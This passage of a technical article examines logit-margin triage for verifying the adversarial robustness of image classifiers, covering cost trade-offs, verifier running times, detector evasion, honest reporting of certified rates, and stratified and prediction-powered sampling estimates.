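Raising the cut-off catches more vulnerable inputs but also flags more robust ones. We can estimate how quickly the number of flagged robust inputs grows by assuming that the logit margins of vulnerable and robust inputs follow normal distributions with the same standard deviation. If a cut-off catches 95% of vulnerable inputs and flags 13% of robust ones, the means are 2.77 standard deviations apart. This implies an AUROC of 0.975, close to the values measured on networks with similar rates.

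The table uses 10,000 inputs, 45% of them vulnerable. The last two columns add a penalty for missed vulnerable inputs to the number of checks, assuming that a full check always detects a vulnerable input.

| Vulnerable inputs caught | Robust inputs flagged | Full checks | Missed | Total cost if a miss costs 5 checks | Total cost if a miss costs 100 checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7% | 4,430 | 450 | 6,700 | 49,400 |
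| 95% | 13% | 4,990 | 225 | 6,100 | 27,500 |
| 99% | 33% | 6,260 | 45 | 6,500 | 10,800 |
| 99.9% | 63% | 7,930 | about 5 | 8,000 | 8,400 |

Going from 90% to 95% takes about 2.5 extra checks for each additional vulnerable input found. Going from 95% to 99% takes about 7, and going from 99% to 99.9% takes about 41.

Suppose missing a vulnerable input is r times as bad as checking one input. If an input has probability p of being vulnerable, skipping it is on average rp times as bad as checking it, so the evaluator should check it when p is above 1/r. With r = 5, the evaluator should check an input only if more than 20% of inputs with a similar logit margin are vulnerable. With r = 100, the threshold is 1%. The evaluator can estimate the vulnerable share from the calibration sample if it contains enough inputs at each level of the logit margin.

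Very high detection rates are hard to achieve reliably. Under the k/(k + 1) rule, an expected rate of 99.9% requires a sample with 999 vulnerable inputs, which in this example means about 2,200 inputs in total. If one miss is as bad as running 1,000 extra checks, using the 99.9% cut-off is worse than checking every input.

A cut-off chosen to estimate robust accuracy may be too low for triage. Ngnawé and colleagues try cut-offs that catch at least 80% of the vulnerable inputs in their sample, and keep the one that best reproduces the sample's robust accuracy. Misses and false flags can cancel out in that estimate. In the bell-curve example, a cut-off that produces about 410 of each gives the correct number of vulnerable inputs, but it misses nearly twice as many as a cut-off that catches 95% of them.

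### Inputs saved are not hours saved

The savings estimate uses one average time for every full check, but running times vary widely. Suppose a quick attack exposes each vulnerable input in 1 second, and a verifier needs 60 seconds to prove that an input is robust. In the main example, skipping the 5,010 unflagged inputs then saves about 85% of the total time, because most of them are robust and would have needed a proof. If proofs instead take 5 seconds for the unflagged robust inputs and 300 seconds for the 715 flagged robust inputs, which are probably closer to the boundary, the same cut-off saves only 10% of the time.

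Measurements suggest that a few inputs often take most of the compute time. In Kaulen and colleagues' study of early stopping, α,β-CROWN ran for 15.2 GPU-hours on 703 problems for a small CIFAR-10 network and solved 619 of them. If the 84 unsolved runs all reached the 600-second limit, they took 14 of the 15.2 hours, and a filter that removed half of the problems but kept those 84 would save at most 8% of the time. The unsolved runs may have taken less than 14 hours, because the total time on another benchmark was too short for every unsolved run to have reached the limit.

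When the verifiers solved a problem, they often did so very quickly. On one MNIST network, α,β-CROWN solved 918 problems, all but one in the first ten seconds. On a CIFAR-10 benchmark called Marabou, the three verifiers solved most problems very quickly or not at all.

The split is less sharp for some sets of problems. Bosman and colleagues ran 107,495 queries on MNIST networks with a time limit of one hour. About 3% timed out and used roughly 13% of the total processor time. Another 6% ran out of memory. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025), which tests tools that verify the code of neural networks, found that the tools produced correct answers at a fairly even rate throughout the 900-second limit.

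Average times also differ between networks. In *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, verifying two networks with the same architecture but different training took an average of 3.5 and 136 seconds per image. The slower network had more than four times as many ReLU units that the solver could not fix as on or off in advance. An evaluator therefore can't reuse the value of c from another network, even one of the same size.

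### Are the slowest inputs the ones still sent?

Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026) note in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* that robust inputs can be much harder to settle than vulnerable ones, which attacks often expose quickly. One of their methods for producing hard test problems computes an input's exact margin and sets the budget just below it, so the input is robust but close to the boundary. Triage with a cautious cut-off flags many inputs like this.

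*Verifying Properties of Binary Neural Networks Using Sparse Polynomial Optimization* (2024) includes results for 15 images on a CIFAR-10 network with binary weights. A mixed-integer solver found adversarial examples for nine images in 0.07 to 87 seconds, proved another robust in 9 seconds, and ran out of time after an hour on the other five. A separate method gave each image a lower bound that proves robustness when it is positive. The five slow images ranked in the middle, with bounds between −31 and 21, while the ten that the solver settled had bounds below −62 or above 31. However, computing these bounds took between 6 and 35 minutes per image, too long for a triage score.

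*Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026), which verifies a whole region of inputs at once, also provides indirect evidence. On an aircraft collision-avoidance benchmark, one check took 182 seconds when it covered only inputs with a confidence of at least 0.99. Lowering the minimum to 0.7 raised the time to 6,742 seconds, and at 0.6 the check timed out. But a lower minimum also enlarges the region to verify, so the extra time may not come from the low-confidence inputs themselves.

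Inputs far from the decision boundary can also be hard to verify. Troxell and colleagues also build networks that give every possible input the same class, so no adversarial example exists at any distance. These networks can still be hard to verify if the verifier treats closely linked ReLU units as independent. An input with a large logit margin can therefore be slow to verify, and skipping it would save more time than the average suggests.

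The logit margin also seems to be a weak predictor of running time. Kaulen and colleagues found that it was among the less important features for predicting α,β-CROWN's timeouts. They suggest that the gap left after the initial attack captures the same information better. The margin mattered more for VeriNet, and they think this is because VeriNet's attack is relatively weak.

Stopping slow runs early deals with the uneven running times more directly than skipping inputs does. On the CIFAR-10 network with 84 unsolved problems, the cautious setting of an early-stopping method cut the time from 15.2 hours to 4.3 without losing any answers. The most aggressive setting cut it to 0.75 hours and lost 15 of the 619 answers. *First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)* (2023) had recommended this kind of early stopping for practical use, although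 the competition's time limits did not reward it.

### Has anyone measured the saving?

*Accelerating Adversarially Robust Model Selection for Deep Neural Networks via Racing* (König, Hoos and van Rijn, 2024) reports the closest published test, which uses the logit margin to order verification, but to find the most robust network in a set. For each network, the method sorts 100 test images by logit margin and verifies them from the smallest margin upwards. After every step, it drops the networks that have fewer certified images than the leader.

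König (2025), in *Automated machine learning for neural network verification*, reports that the race took 12.8 hours for 31 MNIST networks, compared with 1,381 hours for verifying every image on every network. For 27 CIFAR-10 networks, it took 13.2 hours instead of 558. The race picked the most robust network in both cases.

Most of this saving comes from dropping networks. Twelve of the MNIST networks and 15 of the CIFAR-10 networks had no image that the verifier could prove robust, so a race could discard them early whatever order the images came in. Ordering images by logit margin did improve the choice of network on CIFAR-10, where the same race in random order always ended with a less robust one. König also found, using verdicts from complete verifiers instead of attack distances, that vulnerable images tended to have smaller logit margins than robust ones. But the experiment doesn't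 measure how many checks a cut-off would save on a single network, or how many vulnerable inputs it would miss.

No published study appears to have tested the logit margin as a filter before verification and reported both the hours saved and the inputs missed. The saving of about half in the main example is therefore inferred from error rates measured with attacks. Kaulen and colleagues recorded the logit margin, running time and result for each verification run, so they could calculate the hours saved at any cut-off without rerunning a verifier.

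## How can an unverified estimate mislead, and what checks limit the damage?

In the main example, triage skips 5,010 inputs, of which 225 are vulnerable. A real evaluator doesn't know how many of the skipped inputs are vulnerable. They have only a score, a cut-off and the results of some attacks, and an error in any one of these may not be detectable from the other two.

### When the attack and the score fail together

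Ngnawé and colleagues evaluate the logit margin against attack distances, so a vulnerable input that both the attack and the score miss counts as a success. For example, suppose 500 inputs are vulnerable and the attack breaks 400 of them. If the score flags only those 400, the measured detection rate is 100%, but the true rate is 80%.

Shared failures like this are plausible because scores and attacks often use the same information. Gradient masking misleads both gradient-based attacks and gradient-based scores, and a pseudo-margin trained on attack distances reproduces any errors in them. Ngnawé and colleagues acknowledge that their test relies on an attack finding the closest boundary point. They consider this reasonable because no defence has yet proved foolproof, and they suggest adding the CW attack if FAB isn't enough.

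On a small network, an evaluator can look for shared failures by running a complete verifier on a random sample of the inputs that survived the attack. In the example, 100 of the 600 survivors are vulnerable, so verifying 60 survivors would expose about ten vulnerable ones. If the verifier instead proved all 60 robust, the evaluator could conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than about 5% of the survivors are vulnerable. The sample must be random, because choosing inputs that are easy to verify would probably leave out the doubtful ones. If the verifier runs out of time on an input, that input counts as possibly vulnerable.

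When a network is too large to verify, an evaluator can still test the attack. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues) proposes slightly modifying the network so that every input is certain to have an adversarial example. An attack that fails on the modified network is too weak to support claims about the original one. An attack that passes may still be too weak, because the planted adversarial examples may be easier to find than the real ones.

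### Cut-offs that don't carry over

A cut-off fitted on one network can be badly wrong on another. The cut-offs that catch 95% of vulnerable images range from 1.20 to 11.04 on the CIFAR-10 networks and from 1.36 to 3.42 on the CIFAR-100 networks. Even the two CIFAR-10 networks trained with TRADES need different cut-offs, 2.87 and 4.11. A developer could also defeat a fixed cut-off by rescaling the logits.

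The same problem arises when the evaluation changes but the network doesn't. If the ratio of logit margin to input margin were the same for every input, doubling the perturbation budget would double the correct cut-off. A new norm changes each input's distance to the boundary and possibly how the inputs rank. New data can shift the logit margins. If images from another camera have larger logit margins but are no further from the boundary, the old cut-off will miss more of the vulnerable images.

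An evaluator can catch an outdated cut-off by attacking a fresh random sample of inputs whenever the network, norm, budget or data source changes, then checking how many of the vulnerable ones the old cut-off would have flagged. If it flags 95 of 100 vulnerable inputs, the true detection rate is probably between 89% and 98%. If it flags only 70, the evaluator needs a new cut-off.

The same attacks also show whether the score is worth using. Ngnawé and colleagues found that their estimate of Kendall's τ changed little with sample size, down to 100 images. A few hundred attacks that measure distances should therefore be enough to recognise a network like the two on which the logit margin fails.

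### Inputs crafted to look safe

Someone who knows that a system trusts inputs with large logit margins can search for an adversarial example that has one. Ngnawé and colleagues tested only an easier case, using adversarial examples found by FAB. On every network they list, at least 99% of these examples had logit margins below the cut-off, so the score would have flagged them.

But FAB looks for the smallest successful change, so it stops just past the boundary, where the logit margin is close to zero. An attacker can use the rest of the budget to go further. In the toy network from the first section, the boundary nearest to (0, 0) is 0.5 away. With a budget of 1, the attacker can continue to (1, 0), where class B leads by 1. The original input has the same logit margin, so no cut-off on the margin can separate the two. Ngnawé and colleagues leave specially crafted inputs, and inputs from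 other distributions, to future research.

Margin consistency would stop this attack if the ranking held for every possible input. As in the Counter-Attack scheme, an adversarial example within the budget is itself vulnerable, so a correct cut-off would flag it. But researchers have measured the ranking only on ordinary test images, and an attacker will search for exceptions.

A known Lipschitz constant gives a cut-off that an attacker can't evade. Suppose the gap between any two logits changes by at most L for each unit of change in the input. To turn x into an adversarial example x′, the attacker has to close the original logit margin and then open a new one in favour of another class, so

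d_out(x) + d_out(x′) ≤ L·ε.

Every adversarial example within the budget therefore has a logit margin of at most L·ε, so a system that rejects all inputs with margins at or below L·ε catches them all.

*Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses Lipschitz margins to detect adversarial examples under the ℓ2 norm. Its detectors achieved 100% certified detection on a CIFAR-10 network designed to have a known Lipschitz constant. For standard networks, known values of this constant are too large to be useful, so the detectors rely on a local estimate. On a standard CIFAR-10 network, they rejected every adversarial example within the budget, but the formal guarantee covered only 62% to 82% of them. If the local estimate is too low for an input, the guarantee fails without warning.

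A detector with a perfect detection rate can also raise many false alarms. At a budget of 0.5, one of these detectors rejected 93.6% of clean images on the standard network. Adversarial training reduced this to 32.2%, and the detector still caught at least 99% of attacks. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues report the detection rate, the false alarm rate and the certified share together, so readers can see how much of the protection is proven and how many false alarms come with it.

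Detectors without guarantees have a poor record. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) showed how to bypass ten of them, and many failed even against attackers who didn't know which defence was in use.

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, explains why such failures are likely. A detector that reliably rejects every adversarial example within ε of a clean image can be turned into a classifier that is robust at ε/2, though very slow. The classifier searches all points within ε/2 of a perturbed image for one that the detector accepts, and uses that point's class. If the perturbed image is within ε/2 of the clean one, the search will succeed, because the detector accepts the clean image itself. Any accepted point it finds is within ε of the clean image, so it must have the correct class, or the detector would have rejected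 it. Tramèr applied this to 14 published detectors and found that the claims for 12 of them implied a classifier far more robust than any known.

Newer work more often tests detectors against attackers who know about them. *GraphRectify* (2026), which transfers detectors between networks, uses attacks in its final evaluation that try to fool the classifier and the detector together. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) measures how well a classifier and detector work as one system under such an attack. Adding the detector raised robust accuracy from 55.9% for one classifier alone to 83.1% for the combined system. Combining the classifier's robust accuracy with the detector's 73% detection rate, as if their failures were independent, would have predicted 88.1%, which is 5 points too high. For two weaker classifiers, the same calculation was 3 to 6 points too low, so an evaluator has to test the combined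 system directly.

The test set also has to include clean inputs. *Enhancing Adversarial Example Detection Through Model Explanation* (2025) re-examined a detector from 2018 and found that its original test set contained only adversarial examples. A detector that rejected every input would have scored perfectly on it.

Detectors look for inputs that someone has already perturbed, so the evidence on them matters most when a system applies triage to inputs from outsiders. It matters less when triage is used to find clean inputs that someone could perturb. Before relying on a logit-margin cut-off for outsiders' inputs, the evaluator should run attacks that try both to cause a misclassification and to raise the wrong class's margin above the cut-off.

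### Reporting a guess as a guarantee

In the main example, counting unflagged inputs as robust would give a robust share of 57.25% instead of the true 55%. A better verifier wouldn't correct this, because the 225 non-robust inputs that weren't flagged are never sent to it.

Verifying only easy inputs can be even more misleading. Suppose an evaluator has 10,000 inputs, runs a verifier on the 1,000 with the largest logit margins, certifies 990, and reports that 99% are certified. The result proves only that at least 9.9% of the 10,000 inputs are robust. Leaving out timeouts also inflates the certified rate. If a verifier certifies 600 of 1,000 inputs, finds counterexamples for 200, and times out on the other 200, it has certified 75% of the inputs it settled but only 60% of the total.

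A report can avoid these errors by counting each kind of result separately. The table continues the main example. The evaluator checks all 4,990 flagged inputs and a random 400 of the unflagged ones, and the verifier leaves some of them unresolved.

| Result | Flagged | Unflagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified | 600 | 370 | 970 |
| Successfully attacked | 4,275 | 18 | 4,293 |
| Unresolved | 115 | 12 | 127 |
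| Unchecked | 0 | 4,610 | 4,610 |
| Total | 4,990 | 5,010 | 10,000 |

These counts prove that between 9.7% and 57.1% of the inputs are robust. The interval is wide because nearly half of the inputs are unchecked. Any narrower range is a statistical estimate, and the report should label it as one.

Readers also need to know the norm, the budget, the attacks, the verifier and its time limit, and how the evaluator chose the cut-off and the inputs to check. To report robust accuracy, the evaluator must count misclassified inputs separately.

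### Estimating robust accuracy from 500 attacks

The algorithm described earlier estimates robust accuracy by attacking 500 random images and then applying a logit-margin cut-off to all 10,000. It uses the cut-off that best reproduces the sample's robust accuracy while catching at least 80% of the sample's vulnerable images.

Ngnawé and colleagues compared their estimates with the robust accuracy that AutoAttack gives for the full test set, and averaged the error over ten random samples. With 500 images, the estimates were quite accurate on the networks where the logit margin ranks images well. Even with 300, the average error was below two percentage points on most networks. The estimates were inaccurate on the two networks where the logit margin ranks images poorly.

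These errors look less impressive next to a simpler method. An evaluator could attack 300 random images and report the share that are correctly classified and robust. If the true share is 50%, this estimate is off by about 2.3 points on average, or 1.7 points with 500 images. It also works equally well on the two failing networks, because it doesn't use the logit margin. However, part of the algorithm's error may come from using two different attacks. FAB provides the labels for the sample, while AutoAttack provides the reference value, and their results differ by 1.3 points on average for CIFAR-10.

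The 80% requirement may explain the failures. Suppose half of 10,000 correctly classified images are vulnerable, and a poor score must flag 60% of the robust images to catch 80% of the vulnerable ones. The algorithm then counts 2,000 robust images and the 1,000 vulnerable images it missed as robust, so it estimates that 30% are robust when 50% are. Stricter cut-offs would lower the estimate further.

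The algorithm also tunes the cut-off on the same 500 images that it uses to judge the fit. A close match on those images is therefore no evidence that the estimate is accurate. To see what the algorithm gains from the other 9,500 images, let A be the robust accuracy in the sample, and let F and F₅₀₀ be the shares of correctly classified images above the cut-off in the full set and in the sample. If the cut-off reproduces the sample's robust accuracy exactly, then F₅₀₀ = A, and the reported value is

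F = A + (F − F₅₀₀).

The algorithm starts from the plain sample estimate and adjusts it for how the sample's logit margins differ from those of the full set. When no allowed cut-off reproduces A, as in the example of the poor score, F and A + (F − F₅₀₀) differ. Reporting A + (F − F₅₀₀) instead of F would remove most of the error. To get a trustworthy confidence interval as well, an evaluator could choose the cut-off on one half of the sample and compute A and F₅₀₀ on the other half.

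### Auditing the unflagged inputs

A random audit of unflagged inputs estimates how many vulnerable ones the score missed. In the table above, the audit found 18 vulnerable inputs among 400, or 4.5%. At that rate, about 225 of the 5,010 unflagged inputs are vulnerable, with a 95% interval from roughly 130 to 320. The evaluator found 4,275 vulnerable inputs among the flagged ones, so the score flagged between about 93% and 97% of all vulnerable inputs. If the audit had found none, the score could still have missed up to about 38.

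The evaluator must choose the audited inputs at random from the whole unflagged group. Inputs just above the cut-off are more likely to be vulnerable than the rest of the group, so auditing only those would overstate the number of vulnerable inputs missed. Auditing only the inputs with the largest logit margins would understate it.

Unresolved inputs add a second kind of uncertainty. The estimated vulnerable share of the full set is 45.0% if all the unresolved inputs in the table are robust and 47.7% if they are all vulnerable. An evaluator should report both figures, because a larger audit would narrow the sampling error but not this range.

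### Dividing the checks between flagged and unflagged inputs

Checking every flagged input and auditing a few others is an example of stratified sampling, which divides inputs into groups and samples each group separately. Let N_h be the size of group h, n_h the number of inputs checked in it, and p_h the vulnerable share among those. The estimate for the whole set is

p = Σ (N_h / N) · p_h,

and its standard error is

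SE = √( Σ (N_h / N)² · (S_h² / n_h) · (1 − n_h / N_h) ),

where S_h² is approximately p_h(1 − p_h). The last factor reaches zero when the evaluator checks the whole group, because no sampling error remains. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate.

In the main example, 85.7% of the flagged inputs and 4.5% of the unflagged inputs are vulnerable. This gives S = 0.350 for the flagged group and S = 0.207 for the unflagged group. If the evaluator checks all 4,990 flagged inputs and audits 400 others, only the unflagged group contributes to the standard error:

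0.501 · √( 0.207² / 400 · (1 − 400 / 5,010) ) = 0.0050.

The interval is therefore ±1.0 percentage point. A plain random sample of the same 5,390 inputs does slightly better:

√( 0.45 · 0.55 / 5,390 · (1 − 5,390 / 10,000) ) = 0.0046,

or ±0.9 points. Checking every flagged input settles half of the set, but then each audited input has to represent more than eleven others.

The most precise division gives each group a number of checks proportional to N_h · S_h, its size times its spread. Statisticians call this Neyman allocation. Here the products are about 1,748 for the flagged group and 1,038 for the unflagged group, so the 5,390 checks divide into about 3,380 and 2,010. The standard error falls to

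√( 0.499² · 0.350² / 3,380 · (1 − 3,380 / 4,990) + 0.501² · 0.207² / 2,010 · (1 − 2,010 / 5,010) ) = 0.0025,

and the interval to ±0.5 points.

| Plan for 5,390 checks | Flagged inputs checked | Unflagged inputs checked | 95% interval (points) | Vulnerable inputs found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All flagged inputs, then an audit | 4,990 | 400 | ±0.98 | 4,293 |
| Plain random sample | about 2,690 | about 2,700 | ±0.90 | about 2,430 |
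| Stratified, in proportion to size | 2,690 | 2,700 | ±0.52 | about 2,430 |
| Stratified, by size and spread | 3,380 | 2,010 | ±0.49 | about 2,990 |

The plan that finds the most failures therefore gives a less precise estimate of how common they are. Checking all the flagged inputs finds over 1,300 more vulnerable inputs than the plan that estimates the failure rate most precisely, but its interval for that rate is twice as wide. An evaluator who needs both should decide in advance how precise the estimated rate must be, set aside enough random checks of unflagged inputs to reach that precision, and use the remaining checks on flagged inputs.

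Dividing the checks by each group's size and spread barely improves on dividing them by size alone, and it requires guessing the spread. If the evaluator trusts the score too much and expects only 0.1% of unflagged inputs to be vulnerable, the formula assigns just 450 checks to the unflagged group. The interval then widens to ±0.9 points, no better than plain random sampling.

This kind of mistake also occurs in practice. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) studies how automatic scores can reduce the number of human ratings needed to evaluate language models. Human ratings correspond to the formal verification or stronger attacks here, and the researchers had complete ratings to compare their estimates with. They divided the answers into ten groups by score and let each method use a quarter of the ratings. Across 19 question-answering systems, dividing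 the ratings according to each group's spread, as guessed from the scores, changed the mean squared error by anything from a 49.5% reduction to a 71.7% increase, compared with dividing them by group size.

In the worst case, the automatic scores in the top group were almost all close to 1, so the formula cut that group from 25 ratings to five. But human raters had accepted only 77% of those answers. The equivalent mistake in triage would be auditing too few inputs with large logit margins because their scores suggest they are safe. Liu, Zou and colleagues recommend starting with groups based on the score and allocating checks in proportion to group size.

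All the intervals in the table are calculated as if every expensive check were correct. If the check is an attack that misses 5% of vulnerable inputs, the estimated vulnerable share will be about 2.25 points too low. This error is more than four times the best plan's margin of ±0.5 points, and more sampling would not reduce it. An evaluator who uses only attacks should describe the result as the share of inputs that those attacks can break.

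### Correcting the score with a random sample

Prediction-powered inference uses the score for every input and then corrects it with a random sample of expensive checks. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed it for scientists who have many machine-learning predictions but few trusted measurements. For triage, let f be 1 for a flagged input and 0 for an unflagged one, and let Y be 1 if the expensive check finds the input vulnerable. With n checked inputs and N others, the estimate is

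p = (average of f over the N inputs) − (average of f − Y over the n checked inputs),

with a 95% interval of

± 1.96 · √( σ²_{f−Y} / n + σ²_f / N ),

where σ² is the variance of the quantity in the subscript. The second average measures how far the flags overstate the vulnerable share, and subtracting it removes the bias. The interval is narrow when the flags are usually right, because f − Y then varies little.

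For example, suppose the evaluator checks 500 random inputs from the main example and finds that the score wrongly flags 36 robust inputs and misses 11 vulnerable ones. The score then overstates the vulnerable share by (36 − 11)/500, or 5.0 percentage points. It flags 49.9% of all inputs, so the corrected estimate is 44.9%. If the target is a fixed set of 10,000 inputs that includes the 500 checked, the flagged share has no sampling error, so the σ²_f term drops out. The other term is multiplied by 1 − n/N. The interval is then ±2.6 points, compared with ±4.3 points for the same 500 checks without the score.

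The method makes no assumption about how accurate the predictions are, but the prediction rule must not depend on the checked inputs. The evaluator therefore has to set the cut-off using other inputs, which the 500-image algorithm doesn't do.

A poor score can make the corrected estimate less precise than one from a plain random sample. If the flags were unrelated to vulnerability, the interval would be about 40% wider. *PPI++* (2023) solves this by multiplying f by a weight λ chosen from the data, where 0 ignores the score and 1 gives the original method. With a large enough sample, the resulting estimate is never less precise than one that ignores the score.

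In the main example, the best weight is 0.81. With 5,390 random checks, it gives an interval of ±0.52 points, exactly the same as stratified sampling in proportion to size. Both methods use the same information, namely which inputs the score flags. Combining them would not narrow the interval here, because f is constant within each group.

A score with more than two values can still add information within a group. In *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation*, Fisch, Maynez and colleagues (2024) apply the correction separately in each group, with a different weight for each. They designed this for automatic scores that are more accurate on some kinds of input than on others. The logit margin may be such a score, since its correlation with the input margin varies between classes on at least one network where it ranks images poorly.

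Linear correction may add little once the groups are narrow. After dividing answers into ten groups, Liu, Zou and colleagues found that even the best possible linear correction lowered the mean squared error by only 1% to 5%. They also warn about using early results to decide how to divide the checks and then reusing those results in the estimate. On the question-answering systems, nominal 95% intervals from such a procedure contained the true value only 88% to 94% of the time.

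Other recent work uses active testing, which chooses the inputs to check one at a time. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025) notes that some earlier versions divided the inputs into groups by the model's confidence. *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues, 2026) combines active testing with prediction-powered correction. In tests that included image classification, its intervals reached the intended coverage with substantially fewer labels than existing methods needed.

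These studies estimate ordinary prediction errors or human ratings. No one appears to have published a stratified or prediction-powered estimate of robust accuracy based on the logit margin, but researchers could test one with existing data. Ngnawé and colleagues have attack distances for all 10,000 test images on each of their 32 main networks. They could repeatedly draw 500 images, compute each estimate, and compare it with the result for the full set. This test would be most useful on the two networks where the logit margin fails, because a correctly weighted estimate should do about as well there as a plain random sample.
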